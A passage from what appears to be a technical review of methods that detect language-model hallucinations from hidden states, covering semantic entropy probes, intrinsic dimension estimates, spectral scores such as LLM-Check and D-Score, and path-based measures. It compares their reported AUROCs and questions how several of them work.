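Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train a probe to predict that variation. For each training question, they record the hidden state behind one answer, sample ten more at a temperature of 1 and compute their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high and low entropy at the cut-off that makes each group as uniform as possible, then fit a logistic regression to these labels, which can be made without knowing the right answers. After training, the probe needs one hidden state and no extra samples.

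The probes distinguished high entropy from low with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95. They did almost as well when applied to the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They detected wrong answers roughly as well as probes trained on correctness labels, with average differences of less than three points, and did 2 to 11 points better than those probes on datasets not used in training.

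The probes detected errors somewhat less accurately than semantic entropy computed from ten newly sampled answers, which took roughly ten times as much compute. Because the probes are trained to predict semantic entropy, even a perfect one would give a low score to an error that the model repeats every time.

### Longer answers

Most of these tests used short answers to single questions. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on long responses, which mix true and false claims. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and citation in a response and label it as supported or not. A linear probe near the top of the model then scored every token, and each name or date was given the score of its highest-scoring token.

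On long factual responses, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.72 and 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. But on short trivia answers from the 8B model, the plain entropy of the next-token probabilities scored 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92.

The linear probe misses many errors even in the better results. When the cut-off wrongly flagged 10% of supported items, the probe found 59% of the hallucinated items in the smaller model's long responses and 65% in the larger model's. The labels are imperfect too, since a human checker agreed with them in 84% of 50 cases. Obeso and colleagues also counted an item as hallucinated when the search turned up too little information, so an obscure but real name could get the same label as an invented one.

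A linear boundary may not be the best way to separate wrong answers from right ones. Obeso and colleagues raised the AUROC to about 0.90 by also training small adapters inside the model, although this changes the hidden states that the probe reads. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small neural networks beat linear probes at labelling individual tokens. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained five nonlinear probes on Llama-2-7B's own answers to questions about passages, and the probes that combined information across layers and tokens did best. Some of these questions cannot be answered from the passage, and any factual reply to them counts as a hallucination, so a probe could succeed partly by recognising unanswerable questions.

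### What else a probe might detect

This problem affects probes in general, because a probe learns whatever separates the two groups of training answers. Wrong answers differ from right ones in many ways besides correctness. They tend to come from harder questions and certain topics, and perhaps to be worded in certain ways.

Kossen and colleagues' probes did suspiciously well on biomedical questions with Llama-2-7B, even in the earliest layers. Many of those questions call for a yes or a no, which leaves little room for answers to differ in meaning, so a probe could predict low semantic entropy just by detecting a yes-or-no question. To check for such shortcuts, they took trivia questions and added a passage containing the answer to each prompt. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell too, although the probe had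 been trained without passages. A comparison with irrelevant passages would make this result more convincing, since any long addition to the prompt might shift the probe's estimates.

To test the role of the question, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared a probe with a text classifier. The probe used the hidden state at the end of the question to predict whether the coming answer would be right. The classifier used only an embedding of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. On trivia questions like those in the training set, the classifier did slightly better. The probe did better on other factual datasets, which suggests that it detected more than the question's topic. Neither could predict success on school maths problems.

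A probe that detects how hard a question is may still be useful, because models confabulate on hard questions. But it gives every answer to a question the same score, so it can't tell the right sotorasib answer from the wrong one. A fair test of whether a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones compares both kinds of answer to the same question.

Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some of the groups of questions where wrong answers outnumbered the right one or competed with it.

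Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues got a much weaker result in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025). They kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly in about half of ten attempts, so a classifier could not use difficulty or topic to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the wrong answers were confabulations in Farquhar's sense. SAPLMA classifiers trained and tested on these answers averaged between 55% and 60% accuracy. The two findings may be compatible, because SAPLMA reads the last token, where Orgad and colleagues also found a weaker signal, and because Servedio and colleagues used older models, OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7B.

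Comparing answers to the same question still doesn't show what the probe detects. When Obeso and colleagues ran one model on text that another had written, the AUROC of their adapter-based probes typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. So those probes can't depend much on anything peculiar to the model that made the mistake. They may be measuring the reading model's estimate of how plausible a claim is.

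In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) tried to separate believability from truth. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered maths and film questions, and Lu kept one right and one wrong answer per question. Each model then judged whether its own answers were correct. These judgements were usually accurate, so the informative cases are the right answers that a model rejected and the wrong answers that it endorsed.

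Lu computed the average difference between right and wrong answers to the same question in one subject, then used that direction to score answers in the other subject where the model's own judgement conflicted with correctness. In all eight combinations of model and subject, wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to score higher than right answers that it rejected, with AUROCs for this reversed order between 0.57 and 0.87. The pattern remained after adjusting for answer length and probability in a related analysis that separated the effects of correctness and self-judgement.

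These cases are a selected minority, and a probe can still catch many ordinary errors if the model usually evaluates answers correctly. But the result suggests that a probe trained on correctness is likely to miss a confabulation that the model would label correct if prompted.

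## Do wrong answers have a higher intrinsic dimension?

A linear probe needs a large set of answers already marked right or wrong. Yin and colleagues looked for a feature of the hidden states that would separate wrong answers from right ones without any marking, and chose the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe the points around a hidden state. They proposed that this number is higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

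### Dimension from distances

A coiled thread has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though the coil takes up three dimensions of space, because an ant walking along the thread can only go forwards or backwards. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2. Hidden states may likewise lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimension estimates between 5 and 38 for models whose hidden states contain 768 to 4,096 numbers.

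The distances between points are a clue to the dimension. If points lie evenly over an m-dimensional surface, the number within distance t of a given point is proportional to t^m. Halving the radius keeps half of the points on a line, a quarter on a sheet, and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. So in high dimensions, nearly all of a point's neighbours are close to the edge of its neighbourhood.

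Levina and Bickel turned this fact into an estimator in 2004. Let Q_1, ..., Q_T be the distances from an answer's hidden state to its T nearest neighbours, ordered from nearest to farthest.

1. The chance that a neighbour inside the radius Q_T lies closer than t is (t/Q_T)^m.
2. It follows that log(Q_T/Q_j) exceeds a value s with probability e^(−ms). This is an exponential distribution, and its mean is 1/m.
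3. To estimate m, average the logarithms over the T − 1 nearer neighbours and take the inverse:

m = 1 / [ (1/(T − 1)) Σ log(Q_T/Q_j) ]

Suppose an answer has four neighbours at distances 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0. Dividing the largest distance by each of the other three and taking logarithms gives 0.223, 0.105 and 0.051. These average 0.127, and the estimated dimension is the reciprocal, about 7.9. With neighbours at 0.5, 0.7, 0.85 and 1.0, the logarithms are 0.693, 0.357 and 0.163, which average 0.404, so the estimate falls to about 2.5. The estimate depends only on the ratios between distances, so doubling every distance doesn't change it, whereas EigenScore rises with the size of the cloud.

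Real hidden states are unevenly spread, and the estimate changes as the neighbourhood grows. Yin and colleagues correct for this by computing the estimate at several neighbourhood sizes, fitting a curve and extending it back to a distance of zero. On artificial data with a true dimension of 20, the plain estimator gave 15.5 and the corrected one gave 20.3, but on a 10-dimensional sphere both gave about 8.6.

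### The Llama-2 experiments

Yin and colleagues tested the score on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B with four question sets. TriviaQA and HotpotQA had to be answered from memory, while CoQA and TydiQA came with a passage. They drew the 500 neighbours of each last-token hidden state from the 2,000 answers to the same question set.

To choose a layer, they added up the estimated dimensions of all the answers at each layer. The total rose from the bottom of the model to the middle and then fell towards the top, a shape they call a hunchback. AUROC rose and fell in a similar way one or two layers later, so they used the layer just after the one with the highest total. This rule requires no labels, but they noticed the lag on the same four question sets they used for their main results.

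The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four sets.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimension, corrected | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| Local intrinsic dimension, plain | 0.737 | 0.751 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.694 | 0.736 |
| SAPLMA | 0.614 | 0.618 |

Wrong answers did have a higher intrinsic dimension. On TriviaQA the estimate was 8.7 for right answers and 12.0 for wrong ones, and on CoQA it was 14.0 for right answers and 16.1 for wrong ones. Because right answers on CoQA typically had a higher dimension than wrong answers on TriviaQA, no single cut-off would work for both datasets.

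The lead over semantic entropy depends on the prompt. The averages in the table come from prompts without worked examples. Yin and colleagues also tried prompts with five examples on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. For these two sets together, the lead fell from 0.049 to 0.006 with the 7B model and from 0.040 to −0.003 with the 13B model. Perhaps the examples make the model's answers short and uniform, so semantic entropy can group them more easily. If so, part of the original lead came from semantic entropy's poor performance on longer, more varied answers.

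They also sampled the answers for semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5, half what Farquhar and colleagues used. The lower temperature may have made the model repeat some of its wrong answers, which would keep semantic entropy from detecting them.

Yin and colleagues counted an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference, measured by ROUGE-L, was at least 0.5. This test is crude, but they repeated the comparison on TriviaQA and CoQA using an entailment model to grade the answers. Local intrinsic dimension still beat semantic entropy, by 0.781 to 0.715 on TriviaQA and 0.735 to 0.666 on CoQA, so its lead did not come only from grading by word overlap.

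The SAPLMA result is harder to accept. Yin and colleagues trained the SAPLMA classifier on 3,000 labelled answers per set, and took its low score of 0.614 as a sign that a "truthful direction" may be hard to find in practice. The probes in the previous section did much better on freely generated answers, so the low score probably reflects a weak baseline more than a limit on what a trained classifier can extract.

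### How local is the neighbourhood?

AUROC rose as Yin and colleagues used more neighbours to estimate intrinsic dimension, and it peaked when the neighbourhood included almost the whole dataset. About 200 neighbours were enough to match the best entropy method, so there is some signal at smaller scales. Still, it's odd that an estimate of a local property works best when it uses almost all the data.

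When the neighbourhood includes every answer in the collection, the formula compares an answer's typical distance from the others with its distance from the farthest one. The result is high if the others are all about equally far away, and low if some are close.

Isolation alone can therefore produce a high estimate. Suppose an answer has five neighbours in the same direction along a straight line, at distances of 9, 9.25, 9.5, 9.75 and 10. The formula gives a dimension of about 15, although all six points lie on a line, which has a dimension of 1. A wrong answer might get a high estimate because it is unusual. A plain "yes" to a question about a passage would have many near neighbours in the collection, while an invented surname might have none. To distinguish this explanation from a real difference in dimension, one would need to compare right and wrong answers that are equally isolated.

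Another experiment fits the isolation explanation at least as well. Yin and colleagues scored the answers from one question set using neighbours from a different set. AUROC ranged from 0.724 to 0.765, compared with 0.745 to 0.763 for neighbours from the same set, an average loss of only about 0.01. They present this as evidence that the method generalises, which is useful in practice because one stored collection could serve several kinds of question. But answers to trivia questions presumably lie some distance from answers about a passage, and we can't learn much about the surface immediately around a point from its distances to distant points.

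The method can score an answer without labels, but someone must first have the same model answer hundreds or thousands of other questions and store the hidden states. For a fixed number of neighbours, the estimated dimension falls as this collection grows, so adding answers would mean choosing a new cut-off. Choosing one sensibly takes at least a few labelled answers.

### Does mixing human and model text raise the dimension?

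Yin and colleagues expected wrong answers to have a higher dimension. They argue that when a model continues a human-written prompt with something true, the result is close to natural language and has a simple structure, but that when it invents something, the text mixes human and model distributions and is more complex.

However, the model also writes correct answers after a human prompt, so the argument works only if correct answers resemble human writing more closely than wrong ones do.

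In one of two tests, Yin and colleagues ran Llama-2 over the reference answers to trivia questions and compared their intrinsic dimension with that of the model's own wrong answers. The reference answers had a lower dimension at every position, and their dimension dropped sharply near the end, while that of the wrong answers did not. The two sets of answers differ in authorship as well as correctness, since people wrote the reference answers.

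The other test deliberately creates mixed answers by giving the model the first part of a correct answer and letting it finish. When asked who played the title role in the Flint films, the model on its own answered John Cusack. Given "James", it continued with "Garner", but the correct answer is James Coburn. At the last token, the estimated dimension was 5.1 for Cusack, 4.8 for Coburn and 7.0 for Garner. The mixed answer had the highest estimate at the last token in all five printed examples.

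The hypothesis predicts this, but all five mixed answers are also wrong, and some are barely language. One is "ZIP PER1", and another is "THE ADMIRABLE BERTIEL" in place of *The Admirable Crichton*. The high dimension could come from the mixing or from the strangeness of the text. A better test would include mixed answers that are correct.

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to follow instructions and tracked its accuracy and average dimension on two question sets. Both tended to rise, and when accuracy dipped at certain checkpoints, so did the dimension. This is puzzling if errors raise the dimension, because a model that makes fewer errors should then have a lower average, other things being equal. Yin and colleagues suggest that tuning on many tasks makes the hidden states richer. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* reports the opposite relation across Llama models,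 in which better-performing models have a lower last-layer dimension. Average dimension is evidently not a reliable guide to how often a model is wrong.

### Persistent homology dimension

Research on a different point cloud casts further doubt on the idea that human-like text has a low dimension. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, treated the tokens of a single text as the cloud and estimated its dimension by another method, the persistent homology dimension:

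1. Draw subsets of different sizes n from the cloud.
2. Join the points of each subset with the shortest possible network of links, known as a minimal spanning tree, and record its total length.
3. Plot the logarithm of the length against the logarithm of n and fit a straight line with slope κ.
4. The dimension is 1/(1 − κ).

On a line segment, extra points barely lengthen the network because they fall between points it already joins, so the slope is near 0 and the dimension is 1. On a square sheet, four times as many points make the network about twice as long, so the slope is 0.5 and the dimension is 2. A slope of 0.9 gives a dimension of 10. The name comes from persistent homology, because each link's length is the distance at which two pieces of the cloud merge.

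Tulchinskii and colleagues applied this to texts of about 300 tokens, using hidden states from RoBERTa, an older model that processes text but does not generate it. Human writing had a dimension of about 9 in several alphabetic languages and about 7 in Chinese. The dimension of text written by language models was about 1.5 lower.

If resembling human text lowered the dimension, human text should have had the lower value. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because one study used a cloud of tokens from a single text and the other used a cloud of final tokens from thousands of answers. But it is hard to see why resembling human text would raise the dimension in one and lower it in the other.

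*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2026) studied what else changes the persistent homology dimension. The largest differences were between genres. Scientific writing averaged about 8, encyclopedic text about 9, and opinion and fiction up to 10.5. The dimension was higher when a text's vocabulary was more varied and lower when neighbouring sentences repeated the same words.

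Pedashenko and colleagues also shuffled the letters inside each word, keeping the first and last in place. This leaves every factual claim unchanged, yet the median dimension rose from 8.7 to 11.2 in the hidden states of Google's Gemma model, while hardly changing in those of RoBERTa. So the measure can respond strongly to strange spelling, depending on which model processes the text.

Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Metrics and LLMs*, found the same dependence on the reading model. On human-written paragraphs, the reading model accounted for 88% to 97% of the variation in the geometric scores they tested. After they adjusted for length, no score tracked general text quality, but two of the intrinsic-dimension estimates still correlated moderately (about 0.54) with vocabulary variety.

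The persistent homology dimension would be hard to use on most of the answers in this field. Pedashenko and colleagues found it unstable below about 150 tokens and excluded shorter texts, while the answer to a trivia question is often one or two words. It does take extreme values when generation breaks down, very low for looping text and very high for disconnected fragments, but those failures are easy to see without any geometry. The dimension could reveal one wrong date in a fluent paragraph only if that date shifted the score by more than the ordinary differences between genres and writers.

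### A failed replication on newer models

The results for Llama-2 have not held up on newer models. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the local intrinsic dimension score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using five question sets. The original study also used three of these sets (CoQA, TriviaQA and HotpotQA), and neither study included worked examples in the prompts for those three. Wang, Cao and colleagues labelled an answer right if it matched the reference exactly and had a language model judge the rest.

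The table shows average AUROCs using each model's full answer and using only its first sentence. The last row is for a small neural network trained on labelled hidden states.

| Method | Llama, full | Llama, first sentence | Mistral, full | Mistral, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimension | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.563 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.531 | 0.749 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
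| EigenScore | 0.550 | 0.776 | 0.714 | 0.740 |
| Trained network | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |

The first-sentence results are the fairer comparison because Llama often kept writing after its answer until it reached the 30-token limit. When asked when the author of a series of vampire novels was born, it gave a date of birth for Anne Rice and then started to describe her books, so the last token came from the description instead of the answer. Removing the extra text raised the scores of semantic entropy and EigenScore by more than 0.2, but raised the score of local intrinsic dimension by only about 0.05. On TriviaQA, local intrinsic dimension still scored 0.555 with Llama and 0.490 with Mistral, compared with 0.771 for Llama-2-7B in the original study.

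Several differences between the experiments might explain the gap. The newer models had been tuned to follow instructions, while Yin and colleagues used base models for their main results. The newer collections were also larger, with 7,405 to 10,000 answers each. Five hundred neighbours would be only 5% to 7% of such a collection, compared with 25% in the original, and the original method worked best when that share was large. The change of labels is a less likely cause, since the original result held after a switch to an entailment judge.

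The rule for choosing a layer may also be part of the problem. Wang and colleagues found that it often missed the best layer by a wide margin. In the newer models, dimension often has two peaks, one in the middle layers and a higher one near the output, so a rule based on the maximum can choose a very late layer. But a better layer might not be enough. For Mistral on SQuAD, a network trained at the layer with the highest dimension reached 0.868, while the local intrinsic dimension score, taken at a layer that should be nearby, reached only 0.569. The hidden states there held plenty of information about errors that the dimension score apparently did not capture.

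Wang and colleagues thank Fan Yin for helpful discussions, so they are less likely to have misread the method in some basic way. The idea has had modest results with image generators too. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.66 for telling flawed images from sound ones on four image sets.

### Using dimension to choose a layer

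Wang and colleagues found another use for intrinsic dimension. A trained classifier can detect errors well if it reads the right layer, but the best layer varies with the model and the questions. Their method, the first effective peak of intrinsic dimension (FEPoID), chooses one as follows:

1. At each layer, estimate a single dimension for the whole collection of answers. They use a simpler estimator, TwoNN, which depends only on the ratio between each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours.
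2. Go through the layers from bottom to top and mark each local peak.
3. Discard a peak if the dimension then climbs steadily over the next few layers (usually up to seven ahead) and ends higher than the peak.
4. Take the first peak that remains, and train the classifier on that layer.

They suggest that the middle peak marks the layers where a model represents abstract meaning, and that the later peak appears as the model shifts back to representing particular words to predict the next token.

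With full answers, the layers chosen by FEPoID gave average AUROCs of 0.725 for Llama and 0.853 for Mistral. Taking the layer with the highest dimension gave 0.684 and 0.807. A more obvious method is to train a classifier at every layer and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out answers. This did almost as well as FEPoID, at 0.725 and 0.846, and slightly better on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

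FEPoID had a clearer advantage in detecting faulty summaries, averaging 0.771 with Mistral, compared with 0.712 for the held-out error method. It also took about 10 seconds to assess all 32 layers of the Llama model, while the held-out error method took about 30. But the classifier still learns from 9,000 labelled answers, and dimension is used only to choose which layer to train it on. Because that dimension is estimated from right and wrong answers together, FEPoID's success is not evidence that wrong answers have a higher dimension.

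It is also doubtful that these peaks reflect the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, point out that nearly every layer of a neural network is a Lipschitz map, meaning that it can stretch the distance between two points by at most some fixed factor. Such a map can't spread a line out into a sheet, so the true dimension should stay level or fall from layer to layer. Yet when they ran 10,000 passages through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the estimated dimension rose in the early layers, as it had in earlier studies.

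The argument is somewhat more complicated for transformers, because a token's hidden state also depends on the states of earlier tokens in the layer below. The last token's cloud could gain dimensions from those states even if the states of all the tokens together could not. But Schulte and Rügamer find the same contradiction in image networks, where each image has a single representation per layer. They also show that the usual estimators increasingly underestimate the true dimension as it grows.

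Yin and colleagues argue that such bias does not directly matter for detection, which only requires wrong answers to score higher than right ones. That is fair for AUROC, and FEPoID can likewise be a good way to pick a layer whatever its peaks represent. The bias matters more for the explanation, because if the estimates do not follow the true dimension, even a perfect detector would not show that wrong answers lie on a more complicated surface.

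## Do the hidden states of a wrong answer spread out or bend?

EigenScore needs several answers to the same question, and local intrinsic dimension needs a stored collection of answers to other questions. A detector that used only the answer being checked would need less computation and storage. One approach treats the answer's hidden states as a cloud of points, one per token, and measures how far they spread. Another joins hidden states in order and measures the path they form.

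### Measuring spread within one answer

The hidden score, from Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, starts with a Gram matrix, a table of the inner products between every pair of token states. (An inner product is the same multiply-and-add operation that a linear probe uses.) For m tokens the matrix has m eigenvalues λ, and the score is their average logarithm:

hidden score = (1/m) Σ log λ

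Suppose there are only two tokens and both hidden states have length 1. If the states are at right angles, their inner product is 0 and the eigenvalues are (1, 1). If they point in nearly the same direction, with an inner product of 0.9, the eigenvalues are (1.9, 0.1).

Matrix entropy is −Σ p log p, where each p is one of the same eigenvalues divided by their total. Effective rank is e raised to the power of the matrix entropy, which turns the entropy into a count of directions. For example, three equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of exactly 3.

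| Eigenvalues | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.69 | 2 |
| (1.9, 0.1) | −0.83 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| (1.999, 0.001) | −3.11 | 0.004 | 1.00 |

Between the last two rows, the hidden score drops by more than 2, while the effective rank falls only slightly because it mostly reflects the main directions. Doubling the length of every hidden state changes the hidden score but not the effective rank.

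Before Yeats and colleagues tried matrix entropy on planted errors, researchers had used it to study how much information a model's layers hold. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) uses hidden states from several sampled answers, as EigenScore does, so it measures disagreement between answers rather than spread within one.

### What LLM-Check found

Sriramanan and colleagues reason that a model often answers correctly in some samples and wrongly in others, so its internal states should react to false text. They used teacher forcing, running three models over the same passages from FAVA-Annotation, a set of texts written by language models in which people had marked the errors. They computed the Gram matrix over the prompt and answer together, so a long prompt supplies many of the points.

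The hidden score did little better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.58. EigenScore, computed from extra samples by GPT-3, had an AUROC of 0.59. The attention score did better, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.72.

The attention score uses the attention map's diagonal entries, which are also the map's eigenvalues because all entries above the diagonal are zero. If three tokens have self-attention weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the score is (0 − 0.69 − 1.61)/3 = −0.77. Reading the eigenvalues off the diagonal makes the score fast to compute. For all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, it took 0.22 seconds per passage, compared with 2.72 seconds for the hidden score.

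Two other tests in the paper are less favourable. When Llama-2-7B processed news summaries it had written, the hidden score and the attention score both had AUROCs of 0.54, the same as perplexity. This is the test closest to free generation, and it shows almost no signal. On passages where GPT-3 had inserted errors, the hidden score was at chance (0.51) with Llama-2-7B, while a measure of next-token entropy reached 0.77.

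Later re-tests also found low AUROCs. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) reports AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.67 for the attention score on six question sets. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports between 0.52 and 0.58 for LLM-Check on four datasets with three models, including Llama-3-8B, which the original paper also used.

### Does conflict add directions?

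*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason to expect spread. When a model processes a claim that conflicts with what it has learned, its hidden states may have to represent both the claim and some evidence against it. This extra content should spread the hidden states along more directions, which the D-Score counts.

The count uses singular values σ, which are the square roots of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues, ordered from largest to smallest. The D-Score is the number of singular values that satisfy

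σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ

where τ is a chosen tolerance greater than 1. For the eigenvalues (1.9, 0.1), the singular values are 1.38 and 0.32, and their ratio is 4.36. With τ = 5 both directions count and the D-Score is 2. With τ = 4 it is 1.

The paper's introduction reverses the inequality to σ₁/σᵢ > τ, which would count the weak directions instead of the strong ones. This is a misprint, because the accompanying text describes directions that "remain close to the leading one", which agrees with the formal definition.

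Raimondi and colleagues also prove a small theorem, which splits the hidden states into a coherent part S and a conflict part C at right angles to each other. No direction in C may be stronger than the strongest direction in S. If C has q directions with singular values of at least σ₁(S)/τ, adding C raises the D-Score by at least q. The algebra is sound, but it applies to any additional content, including a change of topic. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that long, varied or complex texts could raise the score in the same way.

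The table compares AUROCs on FAVA-Annotation, with the first and last rows taken from the 2024 paper.

| Score | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.584 | 0.582 | 0.571 |
| D-Score | 0.629 | 0.639 | 0.670 |
| Attention score | 0.723 | 0.717 | 0.682 |

The D-Score beats the hidden score with every model, but the attention score, which Raimondi and colleagues leave out of their comparison, does better than both. They also report the best layer for each model, which inflates the result, although a map of the scores for Llama-3-8B shows that many nearby layers and tolerances did about as well. The published percentages imply a set of only 334 passages, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03. On summaries from another dataset, RAGTruth, the D-Score's AUROC ranged from 0.573 to 0.615.

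Some of the other baselines look unreliable. The 2024 paper reports the same AUROCs for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to a hundredth of a percentage point, on perplexity and two kinds of entropy. Two different models are unlikely to match that closely, so one set of figures was probably copied by mistake. Raimondi and colleagues print the same numbers.

They ran one direct test of the conflict idea. They asked each model whether each passage contained a hallucination, then removed the passages whose hallucinations it missed. If the D-Score responds to conflicts that the model detects, its AUROC should rise on the remaining passages. With Llama-3-8B, it rose from 0.670 to 0.725 on a subset of 118 passages. With Vicuna-7B it rose by less than 0.02, and with Llama-2-7B it did not rise.

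Many errors may also involve no conflict. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* distinguishes hallucinations that come from a learned but misleading association from those without one. It argues that the first kind involves much the same internal process as recalling a fact, so hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, true or false. A model that strongly associates a song with Freddie Mercury might therefore wrongly name him with no sign of conflict.

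### Evidence that wrong answers spread less

*D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite pattern. It measures dispersion, the average distance of an answer's token states from their centre, and averages it over all layers. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote its own solutions to school maths problems, the wrong solutions were less dispersed than the right ones, and dispersion alone distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.74.

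Both findings can be true, because dispersion measures distance and the D-Score counts directions. Hidden states can be close together and still vary in many directions. The studies also used different texts, since one used passages written in advance and the other used freely generated maths solutions, which may differ in length between the right and wrong groups.

The explanations are harder to reconcile. Raimondi and colleagues expect wrong text to spread out because it carries traces of conflict, while Ding and colleagues expect it to contract because it carries less information. Both ideas are plausible without the data, so neither gains much support from a result it predicted. Someone building a detector may have to check the sign of the effect for each measure and each kind of text.

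### What it means for a path to bend

A path through hidden states can follow one token up through the layers, which gives 33 points in Llama-3.1-8B, or one layer along the answer, which gives one point per token.

To measure how sharply a path turns, take the step into a point and the step out of it and find the angle between them:

cos θ = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

The path through (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0) takes the step (1,0) twice, so it turns by 0 degrees. The path through (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) takes the step (1,0) and then (0,1), so it turns by 90 degrees. Several detectors that use the path of hidden states do not measure this angle, even when their descriptions mention curvature.

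### Chain-of-Embedding

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at each layer, then follow the average from the bottom of the model to the top. They measure two features of each step:

- Magnitude is the distance between the averages at adjacent layers, divided by the direct distance between the first layer and the last.
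- Angle is the angle between the two averages as seen from the origin, divided by the same angle for the first and last layers.

The angle feature measures the angle between consecutive hidden states as seen from the origin, not how sharply their path turns. The points (1,0), (1,1) and (1,2) lie on a straight line, but the angles between them from the origin are 45 and 18 degrees. Moving the line ten units to the right would leave its shape unchanged but shrink the first angle to about 5 degrees. Wang, Zhang and colleagues themselves observe that the wrong answers in their plots have larger angles because their middle-layer states lie closer to the origin.

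The magnitude feature is closer to a measure of bending. Added up over the whole path, it is the distance travelled divided by the direct distance, which is 1 for a straight path and 1.41 for the path with a right-angled turn. Right answers had higher magnitudes in the initial tests with Qwen2-7B, so their paths were less direct. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare this to deliberate thinking in people, and wrong answers to quick intuition, but they do not test this analogy.

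Two scores, CoE-R and CoE-C, combine the features. CoE-R subtracts the angle feature from the magnitude feature. CoE-C treats each step as an arrow whose length is the undivided distance and whose direction is the angle, then averages the arrows and takes the length of the average. Both scores need only one answer and no labels, and the calculation takes about a millisecond.

In the main test, seven models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table gives average AUROCs. Output entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities.

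| Questions | CoE-R | CoE-C | Output entropy | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.694 | 0.752 | 0.661 | 0.479 |
| Reasoning | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.552 | 0.519 |
| Knowledge | 0.637 | 0.639 | 0.549 | 0.525 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.590 | 0.593 |

Both versions beat the alternatives on average, but the scores are modest outside maths. EigenScore does far worse here than on the short answers Chen and colleagues studied, perhaps because the final hidden state of a long solution depends on many things besides the answer.

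The averages also hide a reversal in CoE-R. On maths questions with Qwen1.5-7B, it scored 0.384, so right answers tended to have lower CoE-R values than wrong ones. Ding and colleagues found the same reversal on school maths with that model, at 0.431. CoE-C did not reverse in either test, scoring 0.772 and 0.711. Without labelled answers, a user could not tell that CoE-R had changed direction.

### Later path measures

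Several newer methods follow the hidden states through the layers without measuring curvature. Ding and colleagues object to averaging all tokens equally, so they average only the hidden states of the tokens that receive the most attention from the last token. They measure how far this average moves between layers, which they call drift, and combine it with dispersion. The combined score, D2HScore, usually beat both Chain-of-Embedding scores, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.98.

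The highest figure overstates what the geometry contributes, because it comes from a reasoning model on reading comprehension, where the probability of the most likely tokens alone gave 0.92. On questions about scientific theorems, the geometry gave 0.76 with another reasoning model, while the best of the seven baselines was near chance.

Zhang and colleagues ask which part of each layer drives its update to a token's hidden state. They compare the direction of the update with the token's attention to other tokens. A close match suggests attention drove the update, and a poor match suggests the feed-forward part did. The comparison gives one number per layer, and a small neural network learns from labelled answers how to combine these numbers.

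The resulting ICR Probe had AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.84 on four datasets. SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, usually scored somewhat lower, but it scored higher on trivia with two of the three models. Since the ICR Probe has only about 16,000 parameters, the comparison suggests that the updates contain useful information in compact form. But the probe is still a trained classifier, and its results don't show that wrong answers follow a path of any particular shape.

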